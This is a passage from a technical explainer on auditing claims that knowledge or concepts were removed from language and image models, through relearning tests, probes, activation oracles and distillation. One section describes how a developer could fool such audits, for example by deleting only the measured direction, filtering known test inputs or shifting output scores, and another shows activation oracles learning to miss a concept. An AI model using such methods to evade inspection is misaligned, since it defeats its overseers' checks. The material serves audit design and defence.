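| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

MCU made little difference to RMU on its own but helped more in combination with CIR. The best combination kept the general knowledge score close to the original 65.1%. Its score of 31.6% after retraining may be near what a model that never learned the material would get, but only a control on the same questions could confirm that.

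This is a problem for an audit with a second model, because an alignment map can have a small average error and still lose low-variance directions. An auditor using the second model may therefore detect changes that retraining easily reverses more reliably than changes that last.

### A collapsed model also fails to relearn

A model that recovers little in a relearning test may have lost the knowledge, but it may also be too damaged to learn. TRIAGE, a set of measurements from Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, helps to tell these apart. Its main measurement uses the gradient of the model's loss, which shows how sensitive the loss on a text is to each weight. It squares the gradients, averages them over a set of texts, and calculates how much the result changes after unlearning. It does this for three kinds of text:

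- the forgotten subject, such as hazardous biology
- related material that the model should keep, such as ordinary biology
- general text from Wikipedia

Ataee and Triantafillou then gave 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same fixed amount of relearning and measured the gain in accuracy on the forgotten subject. The versions fell into three groups:

| What unlearning had done | Methods | Gain from relearning |
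|---|---|---|
| Changed almost nothing | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Changed the subject area but left general text mostly alone | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Damaged the whole model | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0 to 1.2 points |

RMU gained 27.4 points and Adaptive-RMU gained 30.2. An auditor who looked only at the gains would pass the first group, which had never forgotten the subject, and the last, which had stopped working properly. The test is informative only if the model starts out doing badly on the subject it was meant to forget and well on other subjects.

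A relearning test should include a subject that neither the audited model nor the reference models have learned. If the audited model learns this new subject much more slowly than the reference models do, its failure to relearn the forgotten subject is weak evidence that it was removed. This caution applies to Yong and colleagues' Amnesiac model, which resisted relearning but was also very unlike a retrained model.

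Across the 11 models, the change in sensitivity on the forgotten subject correlated with the gain from relearning (rank correlation 0.65). Ataee and Triantafillou do not treat a large change as proof of removal, because suppression or rerouting could also cause one. RMU affected the forgotten subject more than related material in the Llama models but changed almost nothing in Qwen3-32B.

### Training on something unrelated can restore the concept

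If training on unrelated material brings knowledge back, it is hard to argue that the training taught it. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied this in two-layer networks whose stored knowledge is visible in the weights. Each network learned a logical formula such as

(x1 and x2 and x3 and x4) or (x5 and x6 and x7 and x8)

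and had to output "true" when every variable in at least one bracket was true. Each bracket, called a clause, served as one concept. In the trained network, certain neurons have clearly positive weights on the variables of a clause, so the researchers could check whether the clause was still there.

They erased a clause in three ways. The first was gradient ascent. For the second, a task vector, they trained the network further on the clause, recorded how the weights changed, and applied the opposite change to the original network. For the third, distillation, they trained a new network to imitate the old one on examples that leave the clause out. They then trained each network for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded when it could again recognise 80% of the examples that satisfied the erased clause. The table gives the median number of epochs, with the share of runs that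 succeeded in brackets.

| Erasure method | Training on the erased clause | Training on other clauses only | Training on all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 (100%) | 37 (46%) | 9 (100%) |
| Task vector | 10 (100%) | 14 (83%) | 10 (100%) |
| Distillation | 17 (100%) | never | never |

After gradient ascent and task vectors, the weights that encoded the clause pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before, with a cosine distance of at most 0.017. After distillation, the distance was about 1, so the old and new weights were unrelated.

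Kodama and colleagues also measured how far recovery reversed the original edit. For each neuron and clause, they compared the weight changes during erasure and recovery, and calculated what fraction of the recovery lay along the same line as the erasure. For networks edited with task vectors and then trained on unrelated clauses, this fraction was at least 0.99 for the erased clause. Two random directions in a space of four weights would give about 0.42 on average. They conclude that recovery tends to restore the original encoding rather than drift at random.

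The fraction measures direction, not how far recovery reversed the edit. Part of the result may follow from the design. The variables in a clause are interchangeable, so erasure and recovery may each change their weights by similar amounts, which would put both changes along the same line whatever the cause. The return of the erased clause is stronger evidence than the fraction.

*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a forum post, describes a similar experiment on language models that trained six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school maths problems. The version unlearned with RMU rose from 28.1% to 69.5% accuracy on hazardous biology, close to the original model's 73.2%, while its accuracy on general knowledge fell slightly. School maths contains no hazardous biology, so the RMU model must have kept most of what it needed to answer those questions.

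The other methods gave less clear results. The biology score of a model unlearned with gradient difference rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its general knowledge score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%, so the training may just have repaired a broken model. A model unlearned with IDK-AP gained only 5.2 points.

### Distillation into a fresh model

Kodama and colleagues' results suggest that a company could remove knowledge more reliably by moving everything else into new weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using language models with 100 million parameters. The original model had learned English and Korean, and a never-learned model had learned only English. The researchers trained two more models to imitate the never-learned model's outputs on both languages. One started from the original model's weights and the other from random weights.

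Both models imitated the outputs almost perfectly. When the researchers then trained them on Korean, the one that started from the original weights learned it much faster, while the one that started from random weights was about as slow as the model that had never learned the language. The same happened when the skill to be removed was multiplication and division. No test of outputs on these texts could have distinguished the two models, which is strong evidence that an audit needs to examine the weights or retrain the model.

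In practice, a company has no model to imitate that never learned the skill, so Lee and colleagues unlearned the skill with standard methods and distilled the results into randomly initialized models. The new models relearned the skill much more slowly than the unlearned ones, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation helped more when the unlearning had worked well. In the arithmetic test, it helped less after RMU, which left 6.8% accuracy on the operations to be forgotten and only 62% on the others. The best method left 1.3% and 80%.

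Training a new model from scratch is expensive. A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights and repairs them by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + αβ · random noise

When α is 0 the weights don't change, and when α and β are both 1 the model starts again from random weights. A larger α slows relearning but requires more training to repair the model. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, and this reduction in labeling may matter more than the reduction in computation.

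Lee and colleagues got weaker results when they removed hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, an existing model. UNDO slowed relearning but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. They suspect they trained too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. A commenter on *Distillation robustifies unlearning*, a forum post about the work, called the UNDO results underwhelming and guessed that better-targeted noise could achieve near-perfect removal with 1% of the pretraining computation. Nobody has published a demonstration of this yet.

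A distilled model's coordinates are unrelated to the original's, so an auditor using a second model would have to fit a new map rather than rely on a frozen one.

### Two kinds of test disagree about RMU

The same unlearning method can look like complete removal or like almost none. Dingeto applied the multiple-choice readout to Gemma 2 9B before and after RMU. Its accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the baseline of 0.35 for questions that the model had never known. In models trained to conceal their answers from users, but not from the readout, it mostly stayed between 0.85 and 0.93. Dingeto concludes that the readout can separate hidden knowledge from erased knowledge, and places RMU on the erased side. Retraining and other interventions point the other way:

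| Source | RMU model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dingeto | Gemma 2 9B | Readout | 0.85 before unlearning, 0.39 after |
| Dingeto | Zephyr 7B | Readout | 0.91 before unlearning, 0.46 after |
| Deeb and Roger | Zephyr 7B | Retraining on other forgotten facts | Most of the lost accuracy returned |
| Deeb and Roger | Llama 3 8B | Retraining on other forgotten facts | Recovery rate of at least 88% |
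| Xiao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Retraining on other forgotten facts | From 28.7% to 54.6% |
| Ataee and Triantafillou | Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed amount of relearning | Gain of 27.4 points |
| *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Training on maths | From 28.1% to 69.5% |

The retraining experiments mostly used different models from the ones Dingeto tested. None of them used Dingeto's Gemma model, so we do not know whether retraining would have restored its knowledge. The closest match is Zephyr 7B. Dingeto tested a version that someone else had unlearned, and Deeb and Roger retrained the version that RMU's developers released. These may be the same file. If so, the same model gave a weak reading in Dingeto's test and recovered most of its accuracy when Deeb and Roger retrained it.

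The results can all be correct, because the tests measure different things. The readout compares the activations for the four answer options, which differ little if RMU has pushed them all close to its random vector. Retraining can undo the push if the weights that hold the facts are intact. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the weights stay fixed, and does not claim that the model could not relearn it.

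RMU may not meet even that standard. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which people extracted forgotten knowledge from RMU models with hand-written prompts. The forum post also reports a test that deleted one direction from the activations without changing the weights. The direction was the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on forgotten texts. Deleting it raised the RMU model's accuracy from 28.0% to 53.9%. Only 40% of the newly correct answers had supporting reasoning, compared with 63% of those that were already correct, so the accuracy figure probably overstates the recovery.

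An auditor who gets a clean reading from a model unlearned with RMU should therefore treat it as describing how the model currently processes those texts. The RMU grafting experiments described earlier can't settle the question, because the original model supplied the activations.

### Attempts at recovery in image generators

Researchers have run a wider range of recovery tests on image generators, mostly without retraining. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which starts from random noise and, in these tests, removed it over 50 steps to produce an image. They erased ten objects and three artistic styles and used a classifier to measure how often the erased concept appeared. One test searched for an input embedding that makes the edited model draw the concept. In another, the original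 model ran the first 5 steps and the edited model ran the rest.

| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Embedding search | Finishing the original's picture | Accuracy on unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 52.8% |
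| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 52.2% |

All seven methods pass the test with ordinary prompts, but four of them do badly once the tester searches for an embedding. The three that resist the search also do worse on unrelated concepts, so general damage may explain some of their resistance, as it did for the collapsed language models. Resistance also depended on how much the original model helped. When it carried out 10 steps instead of 5, the concept appeared in 21.2% of STEREO's pictures.

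In another test of context, Lu and colleagues masked part of a picture of the concept and had edited models fill the gap. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results, compared with 78% for the unedited model. These figures overstate recovery, because the classifier scored the whole picture, including the part the researchers had supplied. A more informative similarity score, for the masked area alone, was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO, so UCE left more of the ability to fill in the concept than STEREO did.

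The sparse-autoencoder audit in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* uses a dictionary of features, learned from the original model's activations, to find features that respond to the concept and respond less after erasure. It then adds the original model's values for these features to the edited model's activations, and compares the result with adding random features of matched strength. By its main criterion, the concept came back in 40 of 67 combinations of concept and erasure method. It came back in 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving artistic styles or copyrighted material.

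Those totals use the better of two audit versions for each combination, and the researchers had already used the test scenes while developing the audit. When they fixed the procedure in advance and generated new images for one case, a cat erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none of 48 for random features. People judging a separate sample found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 images, compared with 1 of 20 for random features. A test on a newer generator, FLUX, gave 11 of 48 against 8 of 48, which is too small a difference to mean much.

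Even a clear recovery in this audit is hard to interpret, because the added values come from a model that never had the concept erased. They could make the edited model draw a cat when the prompt did not mention one. Some outputs had cat-fur texture but no cat, which suggests that the added features sometimes supplied the visual details themselves.

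## Turning the measurements into a verdict

After the readings and the relearning test, the auditor has to decide whether the company's claim holds. They do this by comparing the audited model's score with scores from models for which the right answer is already known.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A company says it has erased gender at layer 20 of its text model, and that no linear probe trained in the usual way can identify gender there with more than 52% accuracy. It fitted its eraser on ordinary biographies, which contain first names and pronouns.

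The auditor collects 4,000 other biographies and removes the names and pronouns, which leaves weaker cues such as women's colleges and sports teams. Half the people in each profession are women. The second model comes from a different family, and its gender probe is right 76% of the time on its own activations for these texts. The auditor fits a map for each model and applies the same probe to the translated activations. The auditor then compares the probe's answers with the true labels, because agreement with the second model's own gender scores can be a false alarm.

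| Run | Accuracy | What a working audit should give |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71% | Well above 50% |
| Ten never-learned models | 50.8% on average, standard deviation 0.9 points | Close to 50% |
| Audited model | 54.5% | (the result in question) |
| Audited model, shuffled labels | 50.0% on average, 5% of shuffles above 51.3% | Close to 50% |
| Audited model, nationality instead of gender | 73% | Close to the second model's own 77% |

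For the fourth run, the auditor shuffles the gender labels within each profession, in both the training and test biographies, and repeats the whole procedure many times. An average well above 50% would mean that the test labels had leaked into training, for example because some biographies were in both sets.

The controls all came out as they should. The margin of error on 4,000 biographies is 1.3 points, so with 95% confidence the probe's true accuracy on the audited model is at least 53.2%, which is more than the company's 52%. The never-learned models don't explain the score either. Given their average and standard deviation, another such model would score above about 52.5% only 5% of the time. The company's claim is therefore false for biographies without names and pronouns. The share of the original model's advantage that survived is

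(54.5 − 50.8) / (71 − 50.8) ≈ 18%

An eraser such as LEACE isn't guaranteed to work on kinds of text it wasn't fitted on, so the verdict should name the kind of text on which the erasure failed.

The never-learned models are hard to obtain for gender. Without them, the auditor couldn't rule out that the extra 4.5 points come from something correlated with gender, such as hobbies.

### What each pattern of results permits

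The auditor should write down the possible conclusions before seeing any scores:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The probe finds gender in the original and audited models but not in the never-learned ones. | The claim is false for this kind of text. |
| The probe finds gender in the original model but not in the audited or never-learned ones. | This reader finds nothing above a stated bound. |
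| The audited model scores well below 50%. | The signal probably survives with its sign reversed. |
| The never-learned models score as high as the audited model. | A correlate, the map or the second model may have supplied the answers, so the score is not evidence against the company. |
| The probe does not find gender in the original model. | The audit itself failed, because it misses gender even where gender is present. |
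| The map loses nationality in the audited model. | The audit itself failed, because the map does not carry concepts out of that model. |
| Shuffled labels score well above 50%. | The audit itself failed, because the test labels leaked. |

An audit can fail because its criteria are unsuitable. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small language models invented facts and trained matching reference models on the same material without some of those facts, for 45 combinations of model and random seed. Their first set of criteria used fixed limits on how much unlearning could damage other knowledge. The reference models, which had never learned the omitted facts, met all the criteria in only 1 of the 45 cases. Even the models before unlearning, which had lost nothing, usually exceeded the limits. Without these controls, an auditor would have blamed the unlearning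 methods for the failures.

A second test worked much better. It compared a model's loss on new paraphrases of the forgotten facts with its loss on similar facts it had never learned. In all 45 cases, the test rejected the model that knew the facts, and it accepted the reference in 44.

The same test failed on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, where it rejected every unlearned model. The official reference model, retrained without the forgotten authors, could predict much of the wording of answers about them from the style of answers about the other authors. Its loss on the forgotten authors' answers was about 0.5 to 2, versus about 8 on unrelated new questions. No model could reasonably have reached a loss of 8 on those answers, so Yang and Yeung's procedure returns "uncertified" in such cases.

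Controls also improve an audit that mostly works without them. When Zhou and colleagues left out the comparison with retained images, the accuracy of their verdicts on requests to forget a class fell from 99.1% to 84.2%.

### How many test items the audit needs

With n balanced test items, a reader that knows nothing has an average accuracy of 50%, with a standard error of 50%/√n. To differ from chance at the one-sided 5% level, a score must exceed roughly

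50% + 1.645 × 50%/√n

With 200 items, this is about 56%. An exact calculation requires 113 correct answers, or 56.5%.

An audit also needs enough items to find a weak signal that is really there. To detect a true accuracy of p in 80% of audits, the auditor needs about

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

| True accuracy | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 150 |
| 55% | 620 |
| 52% | 3,900 |
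| 51% | 15,500 |

With only 200 biographies, the auditor in the worked example would have failed to distinguish the 54.5% accuracy from chance about 70% of the time. If the true accuracy had been 52%, the auditor would have failed almost 90% of the time.

These figures assume that the items are independent. If 4,000 biographies come in groups of ten written from the same template, and the reader's errors within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the biographies give only as much precision as about 4,000/1.9, or 2,100, independent ones. The auditor also has to allow for repeated attempts. Even if there is nothing to find, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The auditor should choose the layer, map and probe on separate biographies and use the test set once.

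Some tests can't reach significance, whatever the data. Yang and Yeung's test ranks m forgotten facts against n facts that the model never learned, and its smallest possible p-value is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. With four of each, that is 1/70, or 1.4%. They were comparing up to 20 unlearned models at once, which required a p-value of 0.25%, so the test could not have rejected any of their 820 models. With 16 never-learned facts instead of four, the smallest possible p-value was 1/4,845, or 0.02%, and the test rejected 498 models.

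### Reporting a result when the reader finds nothing

If a reader scores 51% on 200 biographies, its accuracy is not significantly different from chance. But its true accuracy could be as high as about 57%, which might matter a great deal to the company's customers. The same score on 4,000 biographies lowers the upper limit to 52.3%.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues give two examples of how little a null result can mean. One of their auditing methods, adapted from earlier work, is meant to distinguish models that have unlearned different data. With ten runs, the confidence intervals were so wide that the lower bound on the remaining influence was zero even when the method made no mistakes. In another experiment, they audited an unlearning method with a mathematical guarantee and set the guaranteed limit, ε, as high as 100,000, which permits almost any difference. The measured bound was still about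 zero. The method may have unlearned far better than its guarantee required, or the audit may have been too weak to detect the remaining influence.

An unlearned model can pass a test without matching a model that never learned the material. Of the 322 unlearned models that passed Yang and Yeung's test, only 28% were close enough to the never-learned level to count as equivalent, given how much retrained models differ from one another.

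The auditor should report an upper bound and say which readers it covers. Suppose the auditor fixes 20 readers before the test, differing in layer, map and type of probe. For all 20 bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, each needs 99.75% confidence, which widens the margin on 4,000 biographies from 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points. If the best reader scores 51.2%, the auditor can report with 95% confidence that none of the 20 has a true accuracy above 53.4% on biographies of this kind. The report should also give the training method and the number of training examples, because the same type of probe might do better with more examples.

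No test of this size can set a useful bound for all possible linear readers, because with 4,096 coordinates some linear reader can usually fit even random labels.

The auditor can, however, measure how strong a signal the procedure would have found. If the company supplies the original activations h as well as the edited ones r(h), the auditor can put back a fraction λ of what the eraser removed:

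h_λ = r(h) + λ(h − r(h))

This equals the audited model's activation when λ is 0 and the original's when λ is 1. The auditor raises λ until the procedure detects gender in 80% of repeated tests. If that happens at λ = 0.1, the auditor can report that the procedure would probably have found gender if a tenth of the removed component had survived in its original form. The procedure might still miss a copy of gender in another form.

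This formula does not work for unlearning that changes the weights. Yang and Yeung instead mixed the weights of a model that contained the facts with those of one that did not. The larger the share from the model without the facts, the more often the mixture passed their test.

### Readers with blind spots

Probes are limited, so an auditor may prefer a more flexible tool, such as an activation oracle. This is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary English about another model's activations. But Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training can make an oracle worse at finding the concept the auditor is looking for.

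They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The five secret words were "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". They then asked oracles with different training to name the word from the model's activations:

| The oracle was trained on activations from | Exact word | Exact or closely related word |
|---|---|---|
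| The model before fine-tuning | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The last oracle did worst, though one might expect it to be a specialist. A linear probe could still identify the word from the oracle's activations far more often than chance, so the information had reached the oracle, but the oracle did not report it. Removing the effects of the oracle's training from a few middle layers partly restored its ability to name the word. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it appeared in every training example and so never helped to tell one example from another.

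Training an oracle on the audited model's activations could create the same fault, and testing the oracle on another concept wouldn't reveal it. When a model had two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The oracle could therefore pass the nationality test in the worked example and still fail to detect gender. The original model is a better control, as long as the auditor uses the same oracle on both models.

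The evidence comes from one base model and five words. The figures above are for models that gave hints about the word. With models trained to refuse questions about it, all the oracles did worse and differed less from each other. An ordinary linear probe may not develop this fault.

### An erasure built to pass the audit

A company that knows the second model, its gender probe and the map can calculate which direction in its own model's activations the audit will measure. It can then delete only that direction and leave any redundant encoding of gender, which another probe could still detect.

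A company that knows the test items doesn't have to edit the model. One of Zhou and colleagues' attacks puts a filter in front of an unchanged image classifier. When the filter recognises an image that the company was supposed to make the classifier forget, it returns stored predictions that the classifier made for a similar image outside the training data. On average, this attack satisfied three checks of the outputs 97.7% of the time.

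A company can fool a test that checks only outputs, even without knowing the exact items. Yang and Yeung took models that still knew the facts and, at the output layer, subtracted 10 from the score of each token in the answers the models were supposed to have forgotten. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed all of their tests that involved no further training. Reading activations from earlier layers should catch this trick, because the subtraction doesn't change them.

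Unlearning can also overfit to the test questions even when the company isn't trying to deceive anyone. In the same experiments, 77% to 87% of models unlearned with methods such as gradient ascent still showed knowledge of the facts when the questions were reworded. The auditor should therefore write new test texts and use at least one reader that the company couldn't have anticipated. A relearning test is also useful, since it doesn't depend on which part of the model the reader is applied to.

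### Access and custody

The access an audit needs depends on the claim. To test what a model reveals in its outputs, the auditor only needs to be able to query it. To test claims about probes and other readers, the auditor needs the activations of both the audited and the original model, at the named layer, on texts the auditor chooses. To test a claim about retraining, the auditor needs the weights, or at least permission to train a copy under supervision.

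Activations are useful only if they come from the right model. Zhou and colleagues' verifier runs the original and unlearned models in a controlled environment that exposes activations but not weights, gradients or training logs. They assume this environment reports the activations faithfully. If the company instead runs the model on its own machines and sends the auditor the activations, it could edit them first.

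The company should also commit to its model before it sees any audit data, for example by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines earlier protocols that use cryptography to prove properties of a secret model. Most of them either did not say when the company sees the audit data or assumed that the company's model or training data could be trusted. The others still proved properties only for the chosen audit data, so the auditor's choice of biographies remains important.

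A workable arrangement might be:

| Item | Who holds it | When the company may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Audited and original models | The company, which publishes a hash of each | At any time |
| Second model and its probe | The auditor | After the verdict |
| Anchor and test biographies, mixed together | The auditor | After it has published the hashes |
| Gender labels for the test biographies | A third party | After the auditor has submitted the predictions |

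If the company has to process the biographies itself, mixing the anchor and test items makes it harder for the company to treat the test items differently. Giving the labels to a third party prevents the auditor from adjusting the procedure until it produces a preferred result. Someone also has to check that the company's customers are using the model with the published hash, because the audit's results apply only to the audited file.

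### Whether final weights can prove deletion

Any audit of this kind faces a theoretical objection. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue that nobody can prove from a model's weights that its developer didn't use certain data, because other data could have produced the same weights.

Their argument starts from how training works. At each step, the company averages the gradient over a batch of b examples and adjusts the weights accordingly. If single-example gradients have a total variance of σ², the probability that a batch's average gradient differs from the overall average by ε or more is at most

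σ² / (bε²)

With large batches, two different sets of examples therefore produce nearly the same update. A company could take its training log, find each batch that contained a person's data, and substitute another batch with almost the same gradient. The altered log would contain a way to reach the same final weights without that person's data, even though the company had not changed the model. Thudi and colleagues demonstrated such substitutions on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, where the real and forged updates differed by only about 10⁻⁶ when batches were large. They conclude that an auditor can verify only the process a company used to unlearn the data.

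In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) later questioned how practical the forgery is. They measured how much an honest training step varies when repeated. At ordinary numerical precision, the differences were at most about 10⁻⁶ and often much smaller. When a forger replaced every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times as large as the honest differences, so a verifier with the log could detect the forgery. The gap nearly disappeared in some cases where the forger replaced a single example and training used a low-precision number format. Honest differences also grew when the verifier used another type of graphics processor, which makes it hard to choose a threshold.

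Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) show in *The Measure of Deception* that the set of data points whose gradient is within ε of a given gradient has a volume that shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d − r)/2). Here d is the number of coordinates in a data point, and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the data barely affects the gradient. If d − r is 20, making ε ten times smaller makes the bound ten billion times smaller. A random data point would therefore almost never work as a forgery. A dishonest company would search for a forgery instead of drawing at random, but Dixit and colleagues argue that the resulting data would be unusual enough for statistical tests to detect. Baluta's *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* describes a test of whether any two samples could have produced the same update at a given training step.

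These replies all assume that the verifier can examine the training steps, so they don't help an auditor who has only the final weights. Other researchers therefore want companies to produce evidence during training. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a cryptographic proof of the unlearning process in which public random numbers determine the batches, so that the company can't search for convenient batches. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) has the company commit to its data beforehand and generate proofs as it trains. Neither approach can supply records for a model already trained without them.

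All four claims from the start of the audit remain testable despite the objection, because they concern what the finished model reveals, what readers can find in it and how it responds to retraining. The objection does apply if the company also claims that a person's data had no part in producing the model. The claim about retraining is the closest to this one, since it also concerns the weights. But slow relearning shows only that the knowledge is hard to recover, so the auditor shouldn't present it as proof that the company deleted anything.

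The reverse inference is also unsafe. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of an image generator that produced SpongeBob even though its developers had trained it on carefully collected, openly licensed images. Similarly, a model that still outputs somebody's phone number after unlearning may have learned it from a copy on another website. The auditor can report that the model can still produce the number, but not that the company ignored the deletion request.
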